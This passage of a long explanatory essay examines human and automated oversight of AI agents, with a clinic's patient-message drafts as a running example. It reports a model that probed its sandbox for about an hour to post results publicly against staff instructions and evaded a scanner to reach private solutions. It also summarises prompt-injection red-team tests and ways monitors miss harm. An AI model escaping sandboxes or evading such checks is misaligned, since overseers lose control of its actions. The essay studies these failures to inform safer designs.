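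People scored much better in the closest outside comparison. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who had to approve or block each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. Most of them let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which would do little harm. They blocked about 68% of the other six.

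Several differences could explain the gap between these results and the 13.6%. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of what each action would do, while Anthropic's testers read shell commands. Yan's participants also answered at most 18 prompts, and over a third of the actions were out of bounds, so they had good reason to stay alert. A clinic can use plain descriptions too, but it can't expect a third of its agent's actions to be out of bounds.

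For a second group in the same experiment, a model approved eight of the actions and passed the other ten, including all seven oversteps, to each participant. Even with this shorter, riskier queue, participants blocked 53.9% of the oversteps, no better than those who reviewed every action. The groups were small and neither queue was long, so shorter queues may still help people who face hundreds of prompts. A third group wrote its own rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. Its members mostly chose "ask me" as the rule and then approved two thirds of the oversteps when asked.

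Auto mode does much worse when a request is vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the goal was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which Tier 2 allows without consulting the judge. Among the 160 actions the judge did examine, it missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues emphasize that this was a stress test and doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. The result fits Anthropic's finding that the judge's main weakness is working out what the user has agreed to.

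The Tier 2 result matters for offices that don't write software. Anthropic lets those edits through because developers can undo them. If an agent's working folder holds live patient records, an edit may take effect immediately, and the office may not be keeping earlier versions.

### Judging a command by its effects

A person reading an approval prompt, like an automated judge, may not be able to tell from a command's text what it will do. The same cleanup command can delete a few temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because a separate file specifies what it deletes.

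Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system that first runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace, then gives a model judge a short list of the effects, such as which files changed. The system keeps the changes if the judge approves; otherwise it undoes them and tells the agent why. The researchers replaced auto mode's judge in Claude Code with this check and compared the two approaches on two benchmarks. On the first, harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 10.0% with the new check. On the second, where the harm never showed in the command's text, the rates were 62.7% and 6.9%.

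In these tests, auto mode's judge ran on an OpenAI model and the agent ran on a third company's model, so the figures don't describe the product that Anthropic ships. But both checks used the same models, so the comparison between them is fair. Observing effects also cut false alarms. In the researchers' own version of the agent, their judge blocked 61.8% of harmless commands when given only the conversation and 1.0% when also given the list of effects, so knowing what a command does seems to matter more here than being strict about it.

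A clinic could similarly run a change to its patient database on a copy first and show the reviewer how many records it alters. This works only for effects that stay inside the copy. Restoring a database cannot take back an email, so Wu and colleagues' system keeps its copy disconnected from the internet.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a comparable feature for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, by OpenAI researchers (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), describes a design that relies more on a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can read files and run commands freely but can't use the network or change files outside certain folders. The judge reviews an action only when the agent asks to act outside the sandbox.

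In an illustrative sample of 10,000 agent actions from inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused 7. The agent stopped to ask the user after only three of the refusals and found a safer way after the other four.

OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product documentation, supplies most of the details for a comparison.

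| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge checks | Anything outside the allowed list and the project folder | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or to use tools that need approval |
| What the judge receives | User's messages and tool calls | User's messages, agent's visible updates, tool calls and their outputs |
| After repeated refusals | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Ends the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |

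The companies disagree about whether the judge should see tool outputs. OpenAI's judge can read them and look things up itself, so it should be better able to tell whether a job number is real, but it is also more exposed to any instructions planted in them. Anthropic has since moved somewhat towards OpenAI's approach. Auto mode's judge now gets a summary of any unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and is told before an upload whether the destination is public. Giving the judge a few facts that ordinary software has looked up seems a sensible compromise, since it lets in much less text that an outsider could have written.

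Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial oversteps, compared with auto mode's 83% of real ones, but artificial cases may well be easier to catch. It also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved themselves, so it rarely blocks requests that people would approve. Because people approve things so readily, this agreement is only weak evidence that the requests were safe. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review can't guarantee security and isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides what it is doing, because such a model could make its request look harmless or do the damage inside the sandbox.

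### Deliberate attacks

Anthropic hired two outside firms to attack auto mode before making it the default. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the judge in response to the first round, and the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

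Trajectory Labs tested planted instructions by running 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This result is weaker evidence for auto mode than it appears, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models with no approval check. The effect of an automated judge is clearer in the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI has released a newer version of Auto-review since that test.

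Zero successes in 72 scenarios is also compatible with a true success rate of around 4% for scenarios of the same kind, and the result doesn't cover other kinds. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a later outside test in which one type of attack succeeded in three of five attempts in one configuration and four of five in another. Those samples are tiny, but they show that the risk isn't zero.

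### Approving plans and approving steps

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action.

Users probably reject many plans because the agent has misunderstood the task or chosen a clumsy method, so a rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmful plans users approve. But the rejections do show that people read plans and form a view of them. A plan is easier to judge than the fortieth request to run a script because it comes once, is written in ordinary language, and can be checked against what the user wanted, which the user knows best.

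Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, though the sample was not representative. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so lack of awareness is unlikely to be the problem.

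In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) drew on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners. They recommend that software distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. With only "allow" and "deny" buttons, a user who doesn't want any customer data to leave the organization has to deny each new route the agent tries. They also advise against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only mean the user is tired.

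This suggests having a person approve the plan and software check each action against it. The judge's most common errors are about consent, and a plan that named its targets, such as "delete these 12 duplicate appointments", would also give it better evidence of that. The published tests don't measure whether this works, and the plan may still need to change after the agent has started.

Anthropic still recommends that users review actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In March it called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on such systems. This advice seems to conflict with a test in which people caught 13.6%. The two are compatible if an engineer making one planned change to a live database reads it far more carefully than a tester reads a prompt. That seems likely, but the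 test did not measure how much such an engineer would catch. Until someone measures this, a clinic would be wise to run the automated check on these actions as well.

### Harm that no single action reveals

Approving actions one at a time also has the same weakness as sorting them one at a time, because a series of ordinary steps can add up to something nobody would have allowed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives examples from a model the company built to work on its own for very long periods.

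In one case, OpenAI's staff told the model to post a test's results only to an internal chat channel, but the test's instructions were to submit them to a public website, and the model followed those. The sandbox should have prevented this, but the model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in it and found one. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from retrieving other systems' private solutions, and the model found a way around it. OpenAI observes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable, and that a persistent model can learn what an approval system fails to catch.

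OpenAI paused its internal use of the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This puts the user on the loop, since software determines when they are called. Auto mode also reviews sequences of actions, but in a more limited way. Its judge can consider earlier tool calls, and when one agent hands part of a job to another, the judge reviews everything the second agent did before the results come back.

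OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI gives no rates, but it reports that the monitor caught considerably more than the earlier safeguards. It judged everything the monitor missed to be of low severity, including a command that would have killed every program the model had permission to kill and did no damage only because it timed out. A clinic should grade such a miss by what the command would have done if it had not timed out.

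When the monitor raises an alert, a person has to interpret a long record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking such records. With the existing display, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

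A monitor of whole sequences can't replace the check on each action, because some steps may have passed their commit points before the pattern is clear. An organisation can reduce this problem by moving the commit point later. If the clinic's agent goes through 300 charts and writes to the patients who are due for a blood test, the clinic can hold the letters in an outbox until the monitor has examined the complete run. A mistake that is easy to miss in one letter, such as another clinic's phone number, is then still easy to fix in all of them.

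## Choosing which cases go to a person

Holding 300 letters in an outbox gives the clinic time to check them, but it still has to decide which ones a person reads. Clinicians have limited hours, and the studies so far suggest that people who must read everything miss many errors. A good escalation rule therefore depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do, and how likely a reviewer is to notice it.

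### What one review is worth

Suppose a draft has a probability p of containing a serious error, and such an error costs L on average if it reaches the patient. Releasing the draft unread has an expected loss of p·L. A reviewer who catches a share c of the errors removes p·c·L of that loss and costs r in time. Reviewers also reject some good drafts. If they do this to a share f of them, at a cost of w each, review adds an expected cost of (1 − p)·f·w. Review pays when

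p·c·L > r + (1 − p)·f·w

If reviewers never reject a good draft, the rule reduces to p > r / (c·L). With L = $5,000 and r = $2, the price of one minute at $120 an hour, review pays once p exceeds 0.11% if c = 0.35, close to the catch rate of the physicians in Baltimore, or 0.05% if c = 0.8. If reviewers instead reject 5% of good drafts and each rejection costs $20 in delay and rewriting, the thresholds rise to 0.17% and 0.075%.

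The average draft at the clinic has a 1% chance of a serious error, so a reviewer with c = 0.35 saves $17.50 for every $2 spent. This is a strong argument for human review where nothing else checks the drafts, even if reviewers miss most errors. The automated check assumed for the clinic flags 288 drafts and leaves 9,712 unflagged. The unflagged drafts contain 10 of the 100 errors, so p is about 0.10%, and the same reviewer saves $1.80 for every $2 spent on them.

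Nobody can estimate L well enough to settle such a close case. If the average loss were $10,000, reading the unflagged drafts would pay instead. The rule is more useful for cases far from the threshold. For example, a wrong answer about Easter opening hours might cost a patient a $20 trip. At c = 0.35, reviewing that answer would pay only if p exceeded 29%.

The clinic also shouldn't multiply an average catch rate by an average loss if reviewers mostly catch the cheap errors. Suppose 90% of errors cost $100 and reviewers catch 60% of them, while the other 10% cost $50,000 and reviewers catch 10% of those. Multiplying the averages, c = 0.55 and L = $5,090, gives a saving of about $2,800 per wrong draft, but review actually saves $554. In Baltimore only a quarter of the physicians dealt with the ketoacidosis, the most dangerous condition in the set, so this problem may well occur in practice.

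### A longer queue can stop fewer errors

The rule treats each draft separately, but adding a draft to the queue can affect how well reviewers read the others. Anthropic's testers stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on. If clinicians tire in a similar way, c falls as the queue grows, and the clinic has to choose the queue length and the threshold for p together.

Suppose the clinic ranks drafts from riskiest to safest and sends the top of the list to clinicians. The queue already contains S wrong drafts, and adding one more draft lowers the catch rate by Δ. Ignoring wrongful rejections, the extra draft is worth adding when

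p·c·L > r + Δ·S·L

The last term, the harm from errors elsewhere in the queue that reviewers would now miss, can be much larger than the cost of a minute of a reviewer's time.

For example, the 288 flagged drafts contain 90 serious errors, and reviewers who catch 80% of them would stop 72. The clinic could add the next 288 riskiest drafts, which might contain three more errors. Reviewers would then have to catch at least 72 of 93, or 77.4%, to stop as many errors as before. If the longer queue lowered their catch rate by three points, they would stop fewer. If the clinic sent all 10,000 drafts, reviewers would need to catch 72% of the errors to stop the same number.

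If review hours are fixed and some drafts take ten minutes while others take one, the clinic should rank drafts by p·c·L per minute and stop when the time runs out. But spare hours alone don't justify lengthening the queue. With 20 hours a month, the clinic could read the flagged drafts in about 5 hours and use some of the remaining time to have a second clinician read them. If each reader caught 80% of the 90 errors and their misses were unrelated, the two together would miss about 4, compared with 18 for one reader. The real gain would be smaller because some errors are hard for everyone to catch.

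It is unclear how fast the catch rate, c, falls as the queue grows. Yan's participants did no better when judging ten actions than when judging 18, so a modest cut in queue length may not help. Before a clinic can use the rule properly, it needs to measure its own catch rate at different queue lengths, which it can do by adding known errors to the queue.

### Five designs for the clinic

The table compares designs for the clinic's 10,000 monthly drafts, 100 of them seriously wrong. It assumes that the automated check catches 90% of the wrong drafts and flags 2% of the others. Clinicians catch 35% of errors when they read drafts without flags and 80% when they read only flagged drafts. They take one minute per draft and never reject a good one.

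| Design | Wrong drafts released | Good drafts withheld | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A clinician reads all 10,000 | 65 | 0 | 167 hours |
| Software blocks all 288 flagged drafts | 10 | 198 | 0 |
| A clinician decides on the 288 flagged drafts | 28 | 0 | 4.8 hours |
| Software blocks the flagged drafts and a clinician reads the other 9,712 | 6.5 | 198 | 162 hours |

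Having a clinician decide on the flagged drafts looks far better than having one read everything, but this assumes that clinicians catch 80% of the errors in flagged drafts, a rate no study has measured for drafted replies. If they caught only 35%, about 69 wrong drafts would go out, slightly more than if they read all 10,000. Reviewing the flagged drafts lets fewer errors through once the catch rate exceeds 39%. For dose errors, a flag that names the conflicting doses should make that rate easy to exceed.

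Blocking every flagged draft releases the fewest errors and requires the least reading. Letting clinicians overrule the software recovers 198 good drafts but releases 18 more wrong ones, at an expected cost of $90,000, or about $455 for each good draft recovered. Writing new replies costs far less: at five minutes each, clinicians could answer all 288 patients from scratch in 24 hours a month, for about $2,900.

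The clinic might therefore do best to discard flagged drafts and have clinicians answer those messages without seeing the drafts. But clinicians also make mistakes, and the advantage disappears if more than 18 of their 288 new replies (6.25%) contain errors as serious as those in the drafts. That could happen if the flagged messages are the hardest ones, and the Baltimore study can't show how often it does. Discarding drafts is also a worse choice when delay does harm, as with an urgent referral.

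The last design is the most cautious, but clinicians would spend 162 hours to stop 3.5 more errors, or about 46 hours per error. That much time may be justified for messages about blood thinners, where L is much higher than average, but not for the whole queue.

### Estimating the chance of error

The rule needs a value of p for each draft, which can come from the drafting model. Software can ask the model how confident it is or read the probability it gave each word. Word probabilities partly measure how many ways there are to phrase something, so they can be low for a correct sentence and high for a common misconception.

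The clinic can check whether such scores are calibrated, meaning that drafts with a stated 1% risk are wrong 1% of the time. This check is hard at the low error rates where the rule applies. To be 95% confident that a group of drafts has an error rate below 0.11%, experts would have to read about 2,600 of them and find no serious errors. For a threshold of 0.05%, they would have to read about 6,000.

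Another approach is to ask several models the same question, or one model several times, and treat disagreement as a sign of risk. If five answers about a missed blood thinner split three to two, a clinician should review the message. Agreement is less informative, because models that share a mistake will agree on it. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested voting as a baseline for their own system. On a set of medical triage questions, accuracy stopped improving after three or four voters. On multiple-choice questions about health and safety, five voters scored 85.2%, while a single model asked once scored 90.8%.

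Selective prediction does not require an exact p. The software ranks cases by risk, handles those below a threshold, and passes the rest to a person. Designers measure its performance by coverage, which is the share of cases the software handles itself, and by the error rate among those cases. Raising the threshold increases coverage and usually the error rate too.

A system can be useful in this way even if it is worse than people overall. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes an older study of mammograms in which the software alone found 84.6% of cancers and the average radiologist found 87.2%. When the software settled only the clearly normal images, referred the rest to a radiologist and helped with the reading, the combination found 89.8% of cancers and wrongly flagged fewer healthy women than the radiologists did alone. In one test set, the software could have settled 63% of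 the examinations. The study used old images, and Health Imaging reports that one of its lead authors worked for the company that makes the software.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal methods are ways of choosing a threshold that come with a mathematical guarantee. The clinic first takes n old drafts that experts have checked, and its software gives each a risk score. For any threshold t, let k be the number of seriously wrong drafts that score below t and would therefore go out unread. The clinic uses the highest t for which

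(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The probability that the next draft is both seriously wrong and released is then at most α.

For the proof, suppose the clinic pools the new draft with the n old ones and chooses the highest threshold that would release at most α(n + 1) wrong drafts from the whole set. If each of the n + 1 drafts is equally likely to be the new one, the chance that the new one is wrong and released is at most α. The clinic doesn't yet know whether the new draft is wrong, so the formula adds 1 to k as if it were, which can only make the threshold stricter.

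Suppose the clinic will accept an average of 20 wrong drafts released per 10,000, so α is 0.2%. With 2,000 checked drafts, the threshold may let through at most three wrong ones. With fewer than 499 checked drafts, no threshold qualifies, and a person has to read everything.

The guarantee holds even if the risk score is useless, but the clinic then saves little work. If the score were random and 1% of drafts were wrong, the clinic could release only about a fifth of its drafts unread. A better score lets the clinic release more drafts under the same limit.

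The main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the new draft could equally well have been any of the checked ones. A flu outbreak, a new type of message or an update to the model can break this assumption. For example, in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, the older version of one product gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. A hospital that kept its old threshold after such an update would be using a different system from the one it had tested.

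The guarantee also requires correct expert labels. If the experts miss errors as often as the Baltimore physicians did, the guarantee covers only the errors they noticed, and the clinic could release about three times as many wrong drafts as it intended.

The limit applies to the average over all drafts. If a tenth of the clinic's messages are in Tamil, the software could release wrong replies to 2% of those and to none of the others while still meeting the 0.2% limit. Protecting Tamil-speaking patients would require a separate threshold based on at least 499 checked drafts in Tamil.

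### Why confidence alone is a poor trigger

Many designs escalate a case when the model's confidence is low, which ignores how large the loss from an error would be. A reply about parking with a 10% chance of a $20 error has an expected loss of $2, but a reply about a blood thinner with a 0.5% chance of a $100,000 error has an expected loss of $500. A trigger based on confidence would send the parking reply to a clinician and release the blood thinner reply without review.

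Kim and colleagues' system rates risk and confidence separately. Language models play roles such as nurse, physician and specialist in up to three tiers. Each model gives a risk level from low to critical, its confidence in that rating, its reasons, and a recommendation on whether to escalate. If any model recommends escalation, the system proposes moving the case to the next tier, which can reject the proposal. In the tests, the next tier accepted 85.0% of proposals from the first tier and 70.1% from the second. The system can also request human review.

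The median confidence of the last model to handle a case was higher when the system flagged the case for human review than when it didn't. Confidence scores above about 0.90 mostly came with a high or critical risk level. The score measures confidence in the risk assessment, so it can be very high for a case rated as dangerous. A rule that escalated only low-confidence cases would tend to keep such cases away from a doctor.

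Kim and colleagues describe this as sophisticated behaviour, but their prompt told each model to escalate if it was unsure or if the risk was high. The result may therefore mainly show that the models followed instructions. The paper also gives no count of the requests, so we cannot tell how many a low-confidence rule would have missed.

A study with six doctors offers some evidence on whether the requests were appropriate. The doctors' average ratings of whether human oversight was necessary were moderately reliable (0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but they barely agreed on whether the system's recommendations were appropriate (0.26). With feedback from doctors, the system got 12 of 20 triage cases right (60%), up from 8 (40%), while the doctors averaged 51.8% on their own. The feedback corrected four wrong answers and didn't make any right answers wrong, which is encouraging but could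 be luck with so few cases.

Removing the first tier reduced safety the most, and putting the strongest model there worked nearly as well as using it in every tier, likely because cases the first tier keeps never reach later tiers. A clinic that can afford only one expensive model should probably use it in the first tier to decide which cases to escalate.

### Mammograms with one reader or two

The strongest randomised evidence for matching human review to risk comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that did not involve generative AI. Software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. Screening with the software found more cancers with 44% fewer readings.

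*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main result, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the raw counts.

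| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI-supported reading, but the trial doesn't establish that the AI caused a reduction. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate could be somewhat higher with AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, also calls the fall non-significant, while ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents it as an effect of the AI. The trial does show that the new method was not much worse, because the top of the interval, a rate 18%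 higher, is just inside the 20% limit the researchers had set in advance.

The counts also help explain the higher share of cancers found at screening. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or some may never have caused harm. The expert panel favours the first possibility because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Another 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and about half of those were high-grade.

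A radiologist read every mammogram, which is the most important detail for the clinic. The trial compared one reader with two, so it supports giving risky cases extra attention, but it didn't test releasing low-risk cases unread. According to ecancer, the first author says at least one radiologist is still necessary. The trial also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the sorting and how much from the marks on the images, since the same women got both.

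In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 and summarised by France's Institut national du cancer, nobody read the examinations that the software rated low risk. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but the recall rate rose by 14.8%, more than the researchers had planned to accept. The comparison was paired, not randomised. The trial is better evidence than MASAI that software can settle some cases alone, although more healthy women may have to return for tests.

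MASAI's results may not transfer easily even to other screening programmes. The trial took place in one country with one AI product, one type of mammography machine and experienced radiologists. Kalyan Sivasailam, who runs an Indian company that makes AI for radiology, said image quality varies so much between Indian hospitals that the software would need testing on the equipment used there.

Cancer screening programmes eventually learn about many of their misses, because the cancers grow and doctors diagnose them. A clinic that uses AI to draft replies to patients may not learn about its misses, because a patient who follows wrong advice may recover, go to another hospital or never connect the harm with the message. The clinic therefore can't judge its threshold for human review by complaints, and has to look for errors among the drafts it released unread.

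## Where removing human review has made outcomes worse

Some organisations have let software advise people, reset their passwords or close their accounts without a person checking the decision first. These cases are useful to the clinic only if it is clear what people did before, what replaced them, and whether a person would have had a fair chance of stopping the error. Few cases meet that standard, and none of those below has independent measurements of outcomes before and after the change. An eating-disorder chatbot and an Instagram support tool come closest. Wrongful account bans are weaker evidence because outsiders can't tell which decisions were made by software. Many people have worried about Meta's automation of its product risk reviews, but nobody seems to have traced any harm to it.

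### Ordinary advice for the wrong reader

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, announced that it would close its human-staffed helpline and that a chatbot called Tessa would take over. The decision came after the helpline's employees voted to unionise, according to CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*. Lauren Smolar, a NEDA vice-president, gave a different reason in an interview quoted by TechTarget, saying that the helpline's volunteers had no crisis training and that NEDA couldn't accept that responsibility. Her concern was reasonable, but it was a stronger reason to train the volunteers than to replace them with a chatbot.

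*NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023) describes how NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, recommended losing weight, counting calories and measuring body fat. This advice was dangerous for people with eating disorders, but doctors give similar advice to many patients, so a filter looking for dangerous text might well pass it. Anyone answering the helpline knew that a caller probably had an eating disorder, so a request for diet tips would have been a warning sign.

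NEDA could have prevented this without having a person read every message by banning weight-loss advice from the chatbot, since nobody on that helpline should receive it. The clinic has a harder problem because the same advice is right for some of its patients and wrong for others. If a patient with a history of anorexia asks how to lose a few kilos before a wedding, the software has to find the old diagnosis in the chart before it can send the message to a clinician.

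An advocate from outside NEDA reported Tessa's bad advice. NEDA at first dismissed her claims, then deleted its statement when evidence supported them. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that NEDA took Tessa offline less than a week after announcing the plan to replace the staff. Taking Tessa offline stopped the bad advice but didn't give callers a person to talk to.

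The case shows that a chatbot can give harmful advice to the people it is meant to help, and that the organisation running it may be slow to believe this. It doesn't show that the chatbot did worse than the people on the helpline on average, because there is no count of how often Tessa or the volunteers gave such advice. It is also unclear how long Tessa worked without the helpline, if it did at all, because Morris describes the replacement as a plan, while CBS News describes it as something that had already happened.

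### One missing comparison, 20,225 people

The Instagram case is better documented because US states require companies to report data breaches. In March 2026, Meta, which owns Instagram, launched an AI support assistant that could resolve account problems from start to finish, including by resetting passwords (Meta, 2026). Meta designed it to replace human support agents for routine account recovery, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

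From 17 April, outsiders used the tool to take over other people's accounts. Meta discovered this on 31 May, 44 days later. In a filing in Maine, Meta reported that 20,225 people were affected, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*. Some later news stories give 34,000, but the filing is the more direct source. The hijacked accounts included the dormant Instagram profile of the Obama White House, where the intruders posted AI-generated images.

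Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes the fault to a bug in the password reset system. The bug caused the system to send a reset link to the email address a requester gave without checking that it matched the one on the account. Whoever received the link could log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication. The intruders could have read private messages, birth dates and phone numbers, though Meta doesn't know what they looked at.

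Meta says the AI tool "worked properly" because the bug was in separate code. That may be true of the language model, but sending the link was the commit point, and neither software nor a person compared the two addresses before that happened. A support agent who saw both could have noticed that they didn't match. It is uncertain whether Meta's agents would have, since fraudsters deceive people too, and Meta hasn't published how many accounts its staff used to hand over by mistake.

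Even a fairly careless human team would probably have exposed the problem sooner. If 1,000 fraudsters approach a team that refuses 90% of them, 100 succeed, but any agent involved in the 900 refusals might mention a strange request to a colleague. If the software accepts all 1,000, there are ten times as many victims and no refusals for anyone to notice. At Instagram, an average of about 460 people a day were affected for more than six weeks.

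Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding links and made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity. It promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool, but its list of remedies doesn't include bringing back human approval. That omission seems sensible, because ordinary code can compare two addresses. The mistake was to remove people before making sure that software reliably performed every check they could have made. A clinic's receptionists probably make dozens of checks that nobody has written down, such as noticing that a caller sounds far too young to be the patient.

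### A better first decision and a worse appeal

Content moderation comes closest to providing a baseline, because Meta has compared language models with the people they are replacing. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the models had taken over more than half of all requests for human review by June 2026, and that Meta expected them to handle 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. In internal tests, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Some insiders said that the rollout was too fast, that the models had blocked or hidden harmless posts, and that Meta lacked good measures of performance, but Meta rejects the criticism.

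Users complain more about banned accounts than about single posts. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English from Portugal to nearly a million followers until Meta flagged their accounts for fraud in March 2026. They appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told them they couldn't ask for another review. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which draws on *New York Times* reporting, presents their case as an AI ban followed by an automated appeal. But Meta said its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, these cases aren't evidence that the new models make worse decisions than people.

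The Next Web reports that Meta planned to have AI handle appeals, while Meta's March announcement listed appeals against disabled accounts among the decisions in which people would keep "a key role". Both statements could be accurate if people design the process and hear only some of the appeals. For a user who has lost a business, having someone consider their explanation matters more than who designed the process.

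An appeal can correct a mistake that the first check could not have avoided. Rachel Froio, a restaurant owner in Massachusetts, lost her Instagram account over alleged child exploitation. She told Boston 25 News (*'More than devastating'*) that she suspects the cause was a video in which she praised her staff with the words "love these kids". If she is right, a brief explanation from her and a look at the video would have settled the matter. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group in New York that celebrates Juneteenth, faced a similar accusation after hackers seized her accounts, and only someone who knew about the hacking could have judged her case correctly.

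Appeals seem to catch many moderation errors in Europe. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures in the EU law's first two years, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles such disputes, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could examine between April 2025 and March 2026. Neither figure separates automated decisions from human ones, and people mostly contest decisions they think are wrong. The figures therefore can't show that automation made moderation worse, but they do show how many errors could remain if appeals stopped working.

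Less effective automated appeals could outweigh Meta's 13% reduction in wrongful bans. If human moderators wrongly ban 1,000 accounts a month and human appeals restore 60% of them, 400 stay banned. If models wrongly ban 13% fewer accounts but automated appeals restore only 30% of them, 609 stay banned. All the numbers in this example except the 13% are invented.

| Who decides | Wrongly banned | Restored on appeal | Still banned |
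|---|---|---|---|
| People decide and hear appeals | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| AI decides and people hear appeals | 870 | 522 | 348 |
| AI decides and hears appeals | 870 | 261 | 609 |

The AI's advantage disappears if its appeals restore fewer than 54% of the wrongly banned accounts. That could easily happen if the model reviewing appeals resembles the one that issued the bans, because it may repeat the same mistakes. The advantage also disappears if the AI makes 15% more decisions than people did, because its lower error rate then produces the same number of errors. The arrangement in the second row is the best of the three, and it needs people only for the cases that users contest.

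Users who can't get a platform to hear their case can appeal to an outside body, but it can do little without the disputed content. Meta supplied that content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes about banned accounts, according to MyJoyOnline. When a platform doesn't send the content, the appeals body rules for the user by default, without judging the ban. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes weekly messages from users who feel that the process has failed them.

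Some people have relied on the press to get their accounts restored. WMAR-2 News' *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook?* reports that Amy Kline, a private tutor, and Mackenzie Blake, a student who also works at a preschool, got their accounts back after the Baltimore television station contacted Meta. Rodney had sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta's staff, but recovered her accounts only when the *New York Times* intervened. Meta's staff could evidently correct these errors, but most of the people affected had no reliable way to reach them.

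### Harm that a fixed rule does not recognise

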